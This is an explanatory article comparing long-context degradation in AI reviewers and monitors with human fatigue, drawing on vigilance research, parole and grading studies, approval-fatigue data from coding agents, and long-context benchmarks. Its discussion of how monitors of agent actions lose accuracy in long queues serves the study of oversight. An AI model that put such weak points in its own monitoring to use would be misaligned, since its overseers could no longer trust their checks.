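# Long-context degradation in AI reviewers compared with human reviewer fatigue

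## Reviewing many proposals, and what counts as fatigue

Long-context degradation, which engineers also call context rot, is a language model's loss of accuracy on a task of fixed difficulty as the text before the task gets longer. It matters because people now often ask models to review long lists of proposals, records or actions and give a verdict on each. Most people who do this work believe that they get tired, and a model that does worse late in a long list looks tired too. Whether the two are similar beyond that depends on what one means by fatigue and on how the model receives the list.

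Suppose 96 proposals are awaiting approval. They might be grant applications, changes to a company's software, or actions proposed by an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using tools). Most are sound, but a few should be rejected. Each proposal is an item, and the person or model that judges it is the reviewer. A model that reviews another AI system's actions is a monitor.

Agents produce such queues faster than people can clear them, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation. Each judgement is also demanding. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that properly approving an agent's step involves assessing it as an expert in the task would, anticipating side effects, and keeping in mind the agent's plan, goals and past actions. These demands make it appealing to use a model as the reviewer.

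### Four ways to put the queue to a model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. The context is all the text available to a model when it writes its next token, including its own earlier output. Ordinary use does not change the model's internal settings, so an earlier proposal can affect a later verdict only if the proposal or some trace of it is still in the context.

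A model can take the 96 proposals one per prompt, each in a context of its own. It can take them in batches, where a batch is a set of items in one prompt that the model judges in one reply. In a continuing session the proposals arrive in turn, and the earlier ones stay in the context along with their verdicts. Or the whole queue can go into one prompt as a single batch of 96. Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens, each proposal 1,000, and each verdict with a short reason 100. The reviewer then works under these loads:

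| Way of reviewing | Separate contexts | Tokens before the first verdict in a context | Tokens before the last verdict in a context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 96 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Batches of 12 | 8 | 12,500 | 13,600 |
| Continuing session | 1 | 1,500 | 106,000 |
| All at once | 1 | 96,500 | 106,000 |

When each proposal gets its own prompt, the model reviews the ninety-sixth under the same conditions as the first. It will still make mistakes, but the length of the queue cannot cause them. Human reviewers, by contrast, cannot start each proposal unaffected by the ones they have already read.

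The continuing session most resembles a human reviewer's workday. Its context grows about seventyfold as verdicts accumulate, much as a person's hours worked and cases decided rise together. In the single batch of 96, the context is long from the start and grows by only a tenth. If accuracy in that batch dropped steeply between the first verdict and the last, the growth in context could hardly explain it. The item's position in the list or the number of verdicts the model had already given would be more plausible explanations.

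Chunking means splitting a queue or a long text into parts and reviewing each in a separate context. This keeps each context short, but it hides cross-item problems, which a reviewer can find only by comparing items. For example, two proposals might spend the same money.

### What the model has read before its first verdict

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises in many successive layers. In the attention step, the model scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those earlier tokens in proportion to their shares. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats. A verdict such as "reject" is one or a few of these tokens. The seventh verdict in a batch of twelve therefore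 depends on the instructions, all twelve proposals, and the six verdicts already written.

A model has read every proposal in a batch before it writes its first verdict, whereas a person working through a pile has read only one. A person who skimmed the whole pile first would have to rely on memory, while the model can still attend to every word.

A human reviewer's early verdicts can serve as the baseline for the later ones. When a model reviews a batch of proposals in one prompt, the other proposals may already have degraded its first verdict, so the proper baseline is its verdict on the same proposal alone in its own prompt. A proposal's position in the batch also affects how the model processes it. In the usual design, attention covers only earlier text, so in a batch of twelve, the model represents the first proposal without using the other eleven, while its representation of the twelfth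 can draw on all the others.

### Three kinds of human fatigue

Psychologists have studied the vigilance decrement longest. It is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals over time on a task. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with people who watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the debate about its nature from then to the present. A queue with three bad proposals in 96 also has rare signals, though reading a proposal takes much more thought than watching a clock.

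Decision fatigue is supposed to come from hard choices. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, reason that hard cases take mental effort, which becomes unpleasant when prolonged, so a tired person gathers less information and relies more on prior expectations. They derived two predictions for nurses on a Swedish medical advice line and found evidence for neither. The first was that a tired nurse would choose his or her own most common urgency rating more often. The second was that ratings would drift upwards, because a high rating is safe and spares the nurse further questions.

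The easy, default answer varies with the job. For the credit officers in Baer and Schnall's *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021), it was refusing the loan, while for a programmer reviewing an agent's request, it is clicking "yes". Andersson and colleagues object that researchers can explain a drift in almost any direction as fatigue once they have seen it. Anyone looking for decision fatigue in the 96 verdicts should therefore name the default answer beforehand.

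Alarm fatigue is a weakening response to warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms behind it. In overload, a clinician gets more alerts, many of them uninformative, than they have the time or attention to sort. In desensitisation, a clinician responds less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly over months. Fewer alerts would fix overload, and changing how old alerts look might help with desensitisation. Records from 112 primary care clinicians in their study showed signs of overload but none of desensitisation. A crowded context could plausibly affect a model in a way similar to overload, but desensitisation cannot build up across separate contexts.

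With AI agents, the same problem is called approval fatigue. Users who must approve one action after another stop looking closely at what they approve, and some stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who let every action through because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These users have chosen to stop reviewing, and a measure of how well people review would miss that choice.

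### Lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval fatigue. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic was testing its own product and making the case for it, but the drop among testers is large. They may have become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or just readier to approve anything.

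Signal detection theory separates the two. Treat a faulty proposal as the signal, and let "yes" mean that the reviewer flags it. Every proposal leaves the reviewer with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty proposals produce more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. H, the hit rate, is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer flags. (Recall, the share of the items a reviewer should catch or keep that it does catch or keep, is the same number when the task is to catch faults.) F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer flags. The inverse normal function, z, converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

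d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence of a fault in faulty proposals and in sound ones. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of the reviewer's cut-off from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the reviewer demands more evidence before flagging a proposal, so a stricter criterion lets more proposals pass.

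Suppose a reviewer starts the queue by flagging 84% of the faulty proposals and later flags only 69%.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the queue | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.49 |

Hits fall by the same amount in both later rows, and only the false alarms differ. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 16%, both measures would have changed, d′ to 1.49 and c to 0.25. The distinction affects which remedies work. Factory inspectors, for example, often catch fewer faulty goods as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change of criterion, and the remedies for that would not fix a loss of sensitivity.

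False alarms are often too rare to show whether reviewers have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the two look the same when the false-alarm rate starts near zero, because it has no room to fall. Suppose Anthropic's testers began by refusing 3% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code users in general refuse permission prompts. If that rate stayed at 3%, their d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24. If it fell to 0.5%, their d′ did not fall, and a stricter criterion explains the whole drop from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands they refused. Telling 3% from 0.5% would take hundreds of safe commands.

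In a short queue, a reviewer may catch every faulty proposal. Catching 12 out of 12, for example, gives a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one trial, which gives 12.5/13, or 0.96. The formulas also assume that the evidence for sound and faulty items follows bell curves of equal width, and yes-or-no verdicts alone are not enough to check this.

### Four tests for the comparison

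Testing for fatigue means checking whether accuracy falls as a reviewer gets through more material, with difficulty held fixed. Difficulty is hard to hold fixed with people, because late cases may differ from early ones and nobody can judge the same case afresh three times in a day. A model can, so an experimenter can place one proposal first, forty-eighth and last among the same other proposals, in three separate runs, and compare the verdicts. A flip is a change of verdict on the same proposal when only its surroundings in the prompt change. Some flips correct errors, so accuracy falls only if more verdicts go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

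One test for fatigue is whether a break restores performance. Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour's rest could reduce or abolish the vigilance decrement. A pause has no effect on a model, which computes the same probabilities from the same context an hour later. The nearest equivalent is a context reset, which leaves only the instructions and the next items in the context. But a reset also removes the earlier cases, which a person would still remember after a break. Recovery after a reset therefore shows that something in the old context harmed performance, but not what it was. A useful control is to replace the earlier reviews with the same amount of unrelated text that contains no verdicts. If accuracy drops just as far, the drop is due to the length of the context and not to the reviewing.

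Researchers still disagree about whether the loss in people comes from lower sensitivity or a change in criterion. Klein and Feltmate find that a stricter criterion is common, and that lapses, in which the observer stops attending for a while, can look like a loss of sensitivity. Accuracy alone does little to separate the two. In the example above, with equal numbers of sound and faulty proposals, accuracy falls from 84% to 69% if sensitivity drops and to 81% if the criterion tightens, but an experimenter who saw only one of those figures could not tell which had happened. Experimenters can learn more by having the reviewer rate each proposal, say from 1 to 6, and trying different cut-offs afterwards. If a lower cut-off restores the lost hits with no more false alarms than at the start, the reviewer could still tell sound proposals from faulty ones.

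Urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention had no effect. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* sets out the view that a stricter criterion comes from flagging motivation. If so, a tired reviewer is still able to do better, and the right incentive should help. For a model, effort means computation, chiefly the reasoning it writes before each verdict, which takes up room in the context. At 500 tokens per proposal, this reasoning would add 47,500 tokens to the continuing session by the time the last proposal arrived, making the session nearly 50% longer than it would be without the reasoning. Extra effort could therefore improve the current verdict but worsen later ones, unless the software deletes the reasoning after each verdict.

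## How people judge long runs of cases

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In the clock test he published in 1948, detection had reliably declined after the first half-hour, Klein and Feltmate write, and the same happened when people listened for sounds. Telling people how well they were doing reduced or abolished the decline, much as a break did.

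### What declines on a long watch

Two experiments from 1963 started the argument over whether observers become less sensitive over time or change their criterion for responding. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that their observers had become stricter but no less sensitive, although hits did not fall in that experiment. J. Mackworth and Taylor, who had people watch a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses, found a loss of sensitivity even in a version of the task where the criterion could make no difference. Their observers responded about every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded at most once a minute.

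By the end of the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman had proposed that sensitivity falls over time only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. He tested this with sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute. In one task, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. In the other, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to remember how loud an ordinary tone was. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, as they do when listeners need stronger evidence before reporting a target. Sensitivity fell only in the loudness task at the faster pace.

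In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. Only three conditions resembled reviewing proposals, which is slow work with symbols, judged against a remembered standard. The average loss in those three was 0.78, but three conditions are too few to establish what happens to a reviewer of proposals.

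Many of these losses are doubtful because false alarms were so rare. Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some named animals without four legs, which people often mistook for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when it was measured over all the words. When the researchers compared the targets with only the confusable animals, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini and colleagues dispute the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to reject sensitivity loss altogether. They also describe a reanalysis of a large data set in which lapses of attention accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

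### Parole rulings between breaks

The best-known field evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after each break.

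The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the default of leaving prisoners where they are. In support, they noted that judges took 7.4 minutes on average to grant a request and 5.2 to refuse one. When they included the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. This hints that deciding matters more than the passage of time, but case count and elapsed time rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

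If the order of cases was not arbitrary, the pattern may have nothing to do with the judge's state of mind. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard examined the original data and 227 further decisions, and interviewed lawyers and a parole judge (*Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, 2011). They argued that prisoners who appear soon after a break are more likely to have a lawyer. If judges also release represented prisoners more often, grants would cluster after breaks whether or not the judges were tired.

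*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) uses simulations to argue that the effect is overestimated, because judges who aim to finish a session at a certain time could also produce a similar slope. Suppose every session lasts an hour and each grant or refusal takes its average time. The judge can then complete an eleventh ruling only if at least ten of the eleven are refusals, since two grants and nine refusals would take nearly 62 minutes. Grants would be rare in eleventh place even if the judge never tired. Real sessions varied a great deal in length, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

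Two of the original researchers returned to the same parole system with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of rulings granting parole fell from about 60% to around 30% as judges heard more cases after a break, roughly half the original drop. The decline remained when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and they found little evidence that it occurred mainly because judges aimed for a particular session length. The decline is probably real, but much smaller than first reported. However, this is not an independent replication, and the two papers give different accounts of how cases were ordered. In the first, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, while in the second, officials said that the prison service set it at random, with some disruption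 from traffic.

Neither paper shows which rulings were right. Meier and colleagues come closest, because they have data on who later returned to prison. They treated a prisoner's place in the session as effectively random and estimated that each percentage point added to the chance of parole cut the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If so, some of the late refusals did harm. But the judges may only have become stricter with all prisoners, rather than worse at telling safe ones from dangerous ones.

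### Coursework and code

Graders work through longer queues than parole judges, and they leave more records. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) covers eight years of coursework at a large American university where staff grade using Canvas software. After cleaning, the main sample held 10 million records. The researchers standardised scores within each assignment and adjusted for differences between graders and for each student's background and past grades. Work graded in 50th to 60th place scored 0.2 standard deviations below the first ten, which is 2 points on an assignment whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

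Work graded later also received more negative comments and, even at the same score, more regrade requests, which Pei and colleagues take as a sign that the quality of grading declined. The increase in requests was well under one percentage point. They also ordered the work by when each grade last changed, so a successful regrade request would move a piece of work later in the order. That alone could explain some of the link between late grading and regrade requests.

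Surname order provides a cleaner test because it does not depend on essay quality. Canvas lists students alphabetically by default, and graders kept that order in over 40% of grading runs. Students with surnames late in the alphabet scored lower in those runs than in runs graded in mixed order. When graders worked backwards from Z, students with surnames early in the alphabet were disadvantaged instead. This is good evidence that order affects grades, but the size of the effect is unclear because the paper's text gives the loss for surnames from U to Z as 0.15 standard deviations, while its chart shows less than 0.02.

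Code review allows a stricter measure, because an experimenter can plant a bug and see who finds it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change spanning five short files. The first file contained one bug and the last contained an unrelated one. The researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

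| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper's headline figure, 64% lower odds of finding the bug when its file came last, comes from the first row. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. But the experiment had too few participants to show that position matters more for one bug than for the other.

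Tiredness is an unlikely explanation because no file was longer than 63 lines and the participants had not been working for hours. They kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have spent less time reviewing the last file. When asked, most did not think a file's position had affected whether they found the bugs.

Fregnan and colleagues also looked at 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and found that files listed later received fewer comments, though fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) checked which files in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects later needed a bug fix. The rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth, a much smaller difference than in the experiment. This rise may be partly due to the size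 of the pull requests, because only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position, and very large ones had more later fixes than those with about ten files.

Reviewers seem to pay less attention to each file as the number of files grows, whatever their order. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. However, files that received more comments were no less likely to need fixing later. Visible activity is a poor measure of how many faults a reviewer catches, including when the reviewer is a model that writes a long justification for every verdict.

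### When people do not get worse

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial of this arrangement with over a million women. In some batches, both readers went through the women in the same order. In others, they went in opposite orders, so one reader saw early the women the other saw late. The trial found no benefit from opposite orders. If readers missed more cancers as a batch went on, opposite orders should have helped, because the two readers would have been least accurate on different women.

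That is strong evidence against reordering as a remedy, but weaker evidence that individual readers stay equally accurate throughout a batch. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, their errors are independent, and the pair misses a cancer only when both readers do. If both read in the same order, the pair misses 1% of cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, the pair misses 2% throughout. So even when each reader's error rate doubles, reordering lowers the pair's miss rate by only half a percentage point, which is hard to detect even in a trial of this size.

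The evidence for decision fatigue in medicine comes largely from records. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites two of the usual examples, that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Doctors may prescribe more later in the day because it is the easier choice, or because the patients they see then differ from those they see earlier.

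Andersson and colleagues designed their study of Swedish telephone nurses to avoid that problem. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. In the early afternoon, nurses nearing the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the second. Both groups took calls from the same pool, in an order that nobody chose.

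In the 9,648 calls from this overlap, the tired nurses rated urgency 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. Their odds of choosing their own usual rating were 7% higher, though the range included no difference. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, found small differences in the opposite direction from what fatigue would predict. In all four tests, the results were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. The study was designed to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also did not test whether the ratings were correct.

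In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers compared nurses taking calls in the same half-hour. People call about different complaints in the evening, when their local clinic may have closed, so comparing ratings only by hour could make this difference look like an effect of fatigue.

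A null result in one job does not rule out an effect in others. In an earlier study that Persson, one of the four researchers, worked on, the share of an orthopaedic clinic's patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% between the first and last patient of a half-day shift. Financial analysts' forecasts can be checked against actual earnings, and in a study of 605,835 of these forecasts, also among the 23 articles, accuracy fell as analysts issued more in a day.

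### Effects of sequence without tiredness

A reviewer's verdict can depend on earlier cases even when the reviewer is fresh. In a contrast effect, an average proposal looks weak because the one before it was excellent. In the gambler's fallacy, the reviewer reacts to the previous verdicts instead. After three approvals in a row, a fourth feels improbable, so the reviewer looks harder for a reason to refuse. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found signs of this fallacy in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

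Neither effect necessarily causes a decline over the day. For example, a reviewer might approve half of all proposals, but only 45% of those that follow an approval and 55% of those that follow a refusal. The approval rate would still be 50% at every position in the queue, because the two influences cancel out. A plot of approvals against position would be flat and would not reveal the effect. Detecting it requires comparing cases that follow an approval with cases that follow a refusal.

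Other sequence effects do produce a trend over a session. Pei and colleagues mention generosity erosion, where evaluators who have been lenient early on become harsher later, and narrow bracketing, where people try to keep each session balanced. A judge who felt that a session should not contain too many releases would grant parole freely at first, become stricter, and start afresh after lunch, which would produce the parole curve without hunger or exhaustion.

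The parole data give little support to contrast or streak avoidance as an explanation, since either would make a grant less likely after other grants. Danziger and colleagues controlled for the share of requests a judge had granted so far that day and found that the next prisoner was more likely to succeed when that share was higher. Meier and colleagues also found that a grant was more likely straight after another grant. They mention a study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants, the opposite of the trend in the parole data.

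Even the stricter criterion in vigilance experiments may come from learning. People often start a watch expecting more signals than there are. When they find few, they sensibly respond less often, closer to the true signal rate, which reduces hits as well as false alarms. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies supported this adjustment as a major contributor to the shift in criterion.

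### What a model would have to reproduce

Whether people get worse over a long run depends on the task. People got worse within half an hour at watching a clock, while nurses rated patients much the same way after 26 calls as after four. A model would be a good analogue of a human reviewer only if its accuracy also fell unevenly across tasks as its context grew, ideally on the same tasks. Parasuraman's experiment suggests one task to compare, since his listeners lost sensitivity when they had to hold a standard in memory at a fast pace. A model's instructions contain the standard, so if the model also loses sensitivity, the cause cannot be a fading memory of the standard in quite the same sense.

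Testing the effect of feedback would help distinguish the two kinds of decline. Mackworth's observers declined less when they were told how they were doing. An experimenter can give a model the correct answer after each verdict, but every answer lengthens the context. If context length causes the model's decline, feedback should help it less than it helps people, and may make its verdicts worse.

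Tests should also vary the proportion of faulty proposals. A model may flag fewer proposals late in a queue because it has seen few faulty ones and has adjusted its expectations, as human observers do. If so, the decline should shrink or reverse in a queue where half the proposals are faulty. A decline due to length alone should appear in both queues.

Sequence effects are easier to isolate in a model than in a human judge. An experimenter can change only the recorded verdict on the previous proposal, from "approve" to "reject". If the next verdict changes, the model is reacting to the earlier decision. If the next verdict changes only when the experimenter replaces the previous proposal with a stronger or weaker one, the cause is contrast. Both effects can occur at the second item in a queue, long before the context fills.

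## Finding one fact in a long text

The most common test of long-context degradation is to hide one fact in a long text and ask a model about it. The experimenter can keep the fact and question fixed and change only the amount of surrounding text. Researchers have made these tests harder several times since 2023 because models kept doing well on the easy versions. How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how much the question reveals about what to look for.

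### A dip in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each one to a model with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the closest matches that a search system could find without the answer in them. The researchers then moved the answer passage from place to place and counted how often a correct answer appeared in the model's reply. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, two models of the time scored as follows:

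| Place of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st of 20 | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| Answer passage alone | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was more accurate when the passage containing the answer came near the start or end of the text than when it came in the middle. With that passage in tenth place, the model did slightly worse than when it had no passages and had to rely on what it had learned in training. Claude's accuracy barely changed with the passage's position. But adding 19 other passages lowered both models' accuracy by at least 12 points, even with the right passage in its best position, so extra text can reduce accuracy even when position has little effect.

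The U-shaped pattern is a poor match for fatigue. A tired reviewer should do worst at the end of the pile, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy partly recovered at the end of its input without any break. Liu and colleagues compare the pattern to the serial-position effect in human memory, in which people remember the first and last items of a list best. That comparison is loose because the model still has access to its whole input when it answers.

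The researchers also tried random Wikipedia passages in place of the near misses. Accuracy rose for every model, but it still depended on where the answer was. To remove meaning altogether, they then gave models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context scored 45.6% when the pair was in the worst position, but 100% when the wanted identifier was stated before the list as well as after it. Attention covers only earlier text, so an identifier stated only after the list can't affect how the model processes the pairs. Review instructions usually come first, which avoids this problem. However, stating the question twice made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, where the answer was not an exact match for the question.

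### Needles in haystacks

Later in 2023, Gregory Kamradt ran a simpler test that became the standard one. Kamradt hid a "needle", a sentence recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day, in a "haystack" of essays by the investor Paul Graham. According to the results slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, Kamradt tested GPT-4 at 15 text lengths, up to 128,000 tokens, with the needle at 15 depths. GPT-4 began to miss the needle in the longest texts when it was between 10% and 50% of the way through. Claude 2.1's accuracy fell as the text grew to 200,000 tokens.

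The GPT-4 grid had only one or two trials at each point. In a forum post, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, another user describes repeating the test at 60,000 to 120,000 tokens and retrieving the needle every time. Either the original misses were partly chance, or small differences in set-up affected the results considerably.

By 2024 many models scored almost perfectly. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, responded with 13 harder tasks in four groups. A queue of proposals offers a rough equivalent of each:

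| Group | What the model has to do | Rough equivalent in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Return one or more hidden values, sometimes among decoys | Give the budget of proposal 41 |
| Tracing | Follow a chain such as X2 = X1, X3 = X2, and list every name for one value | Follow a payment through several companies |
| Aggregation | List the most frequent words in the text | Name the supplier that appears most often |
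| Question answering | Answer from one passage among many | Say when a particular project ends |

"RULER: What's the Real Context Size of Your Long-Context Language Models?" defines a model's effective context length as the longest tested length at which its average score stays above 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models tested had an advertised length of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half scored above 85.6% at 32,000. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, which gave it an effective length of 64,000, half the advertised figure. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 94.4% at 128,000.

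A fixed pass mark mixes general ability with resistance to length. The model LWM scored 82.3% at 4,000 tokens and 65.0% at 128,000, so it never passed. Mistral 7B passed up to 16,000 tokens, then fell to 13.8% at 128,000. Mistral ranks higher by effective length, the longest text at which a model passes, although its score fell far more as the text grew.

Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Yi-34B. When they filled the haystack entirely with decoy needles, its accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by about 15 points when they asked for eight values instead of one. In a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of the model's output was copied from the worked example in its instructions. It never did this with short texts. An AI reviewer that failed in this way might return the sample verdict from its instructions for proposal after proposal.

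### When the question and the fact share no words

In most of these tests, the question shares some words with the fact, so a model can find the fact by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes those shared words. In a typical example, the text states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must connect the opera house with Dresden. A harder version asks about the state of Saxony instead, so the model must also connect Dresden with Saxony.

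The researchers wrote 58 pairs of needles and questions and put each needle in 26 places in five different haystacks, for 7,540 trials at each length. They compared each model's scores on longer texts with its own score on texts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% on the short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Ten of the 12 models lost at least half of their short-text score.

Their most useful experiment for understanding review changed only the question. These are the results for one model, Llama 3.3 70B:

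| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the needle's own keyword (the opera house) | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One step away (Dresden) | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One step away, with four names to choose from | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two steps away (Saxony) | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two steps away, with four names to choose from | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

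At 32,000 tokens, accuracy ranges from 25.9% to 98.5% depending on the question. Offering four names to choose from raises accuracy, and guessing explains little of the gain. If the model knew the answer 25.9% of the time and otherwise guessed among the four names, it would score about 44%, half its actual score. The names seem to help because they occur in the text, so the model can find and compare the four sentences that contain them.

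The position of the needle mattered less as the questions got harder. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy on questions one step away from the needle dipped when the needle was in the middle of the text, but accuracy on questions two steps away was low everywhere, even at the edges. Modarressi and colleagues then kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and added text before it. Accuracy still fell, so the distance between needle and question cannot fully explain the drop.

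Extra reasoning helped only partly. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote out its reasoning first, its score on two-step questions rose from 25.9% to 34.3% at 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered the ten hardest questions almost perfectly in short texts but got 31.1% right at 32,000 tokens. Inserting one irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. The researchers define effective length as the longest text at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score.

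Irrelevant text does little harm when the model doesn't have to search it. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026) put 15,000 words of irrelevant text before 200 general-knowledge questions that could be answered without it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 98%, against 98.5% with no added text, a difference of one question. In NoLiMa, where the model had to find a fact in the text, the same model scored 51.8% at 16,000 tokens, a somewhat shorter text.

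### The same fact in more text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers objected that NoLiMa tests two abilities at once, because a model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is will fail at any length. They wrote needles that need no outside knowledge and varied how closely the needle resembled the question. They measured resemblance by using software to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the two lists. They tested each pair of question and needle at eight text lengths and 11 needle positions.

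One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. In short texts, the models did well even when the needle (the passage containing the answer) only loosely resembled the question. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster for the looser matches. Only the amount of irrelevant text had changed, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain the decline.

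The researchers also wrote four distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. These described the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the author had since stopped believing. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. The distractors lowered accuracy more in longer texts, and some had a much larger effect than others.

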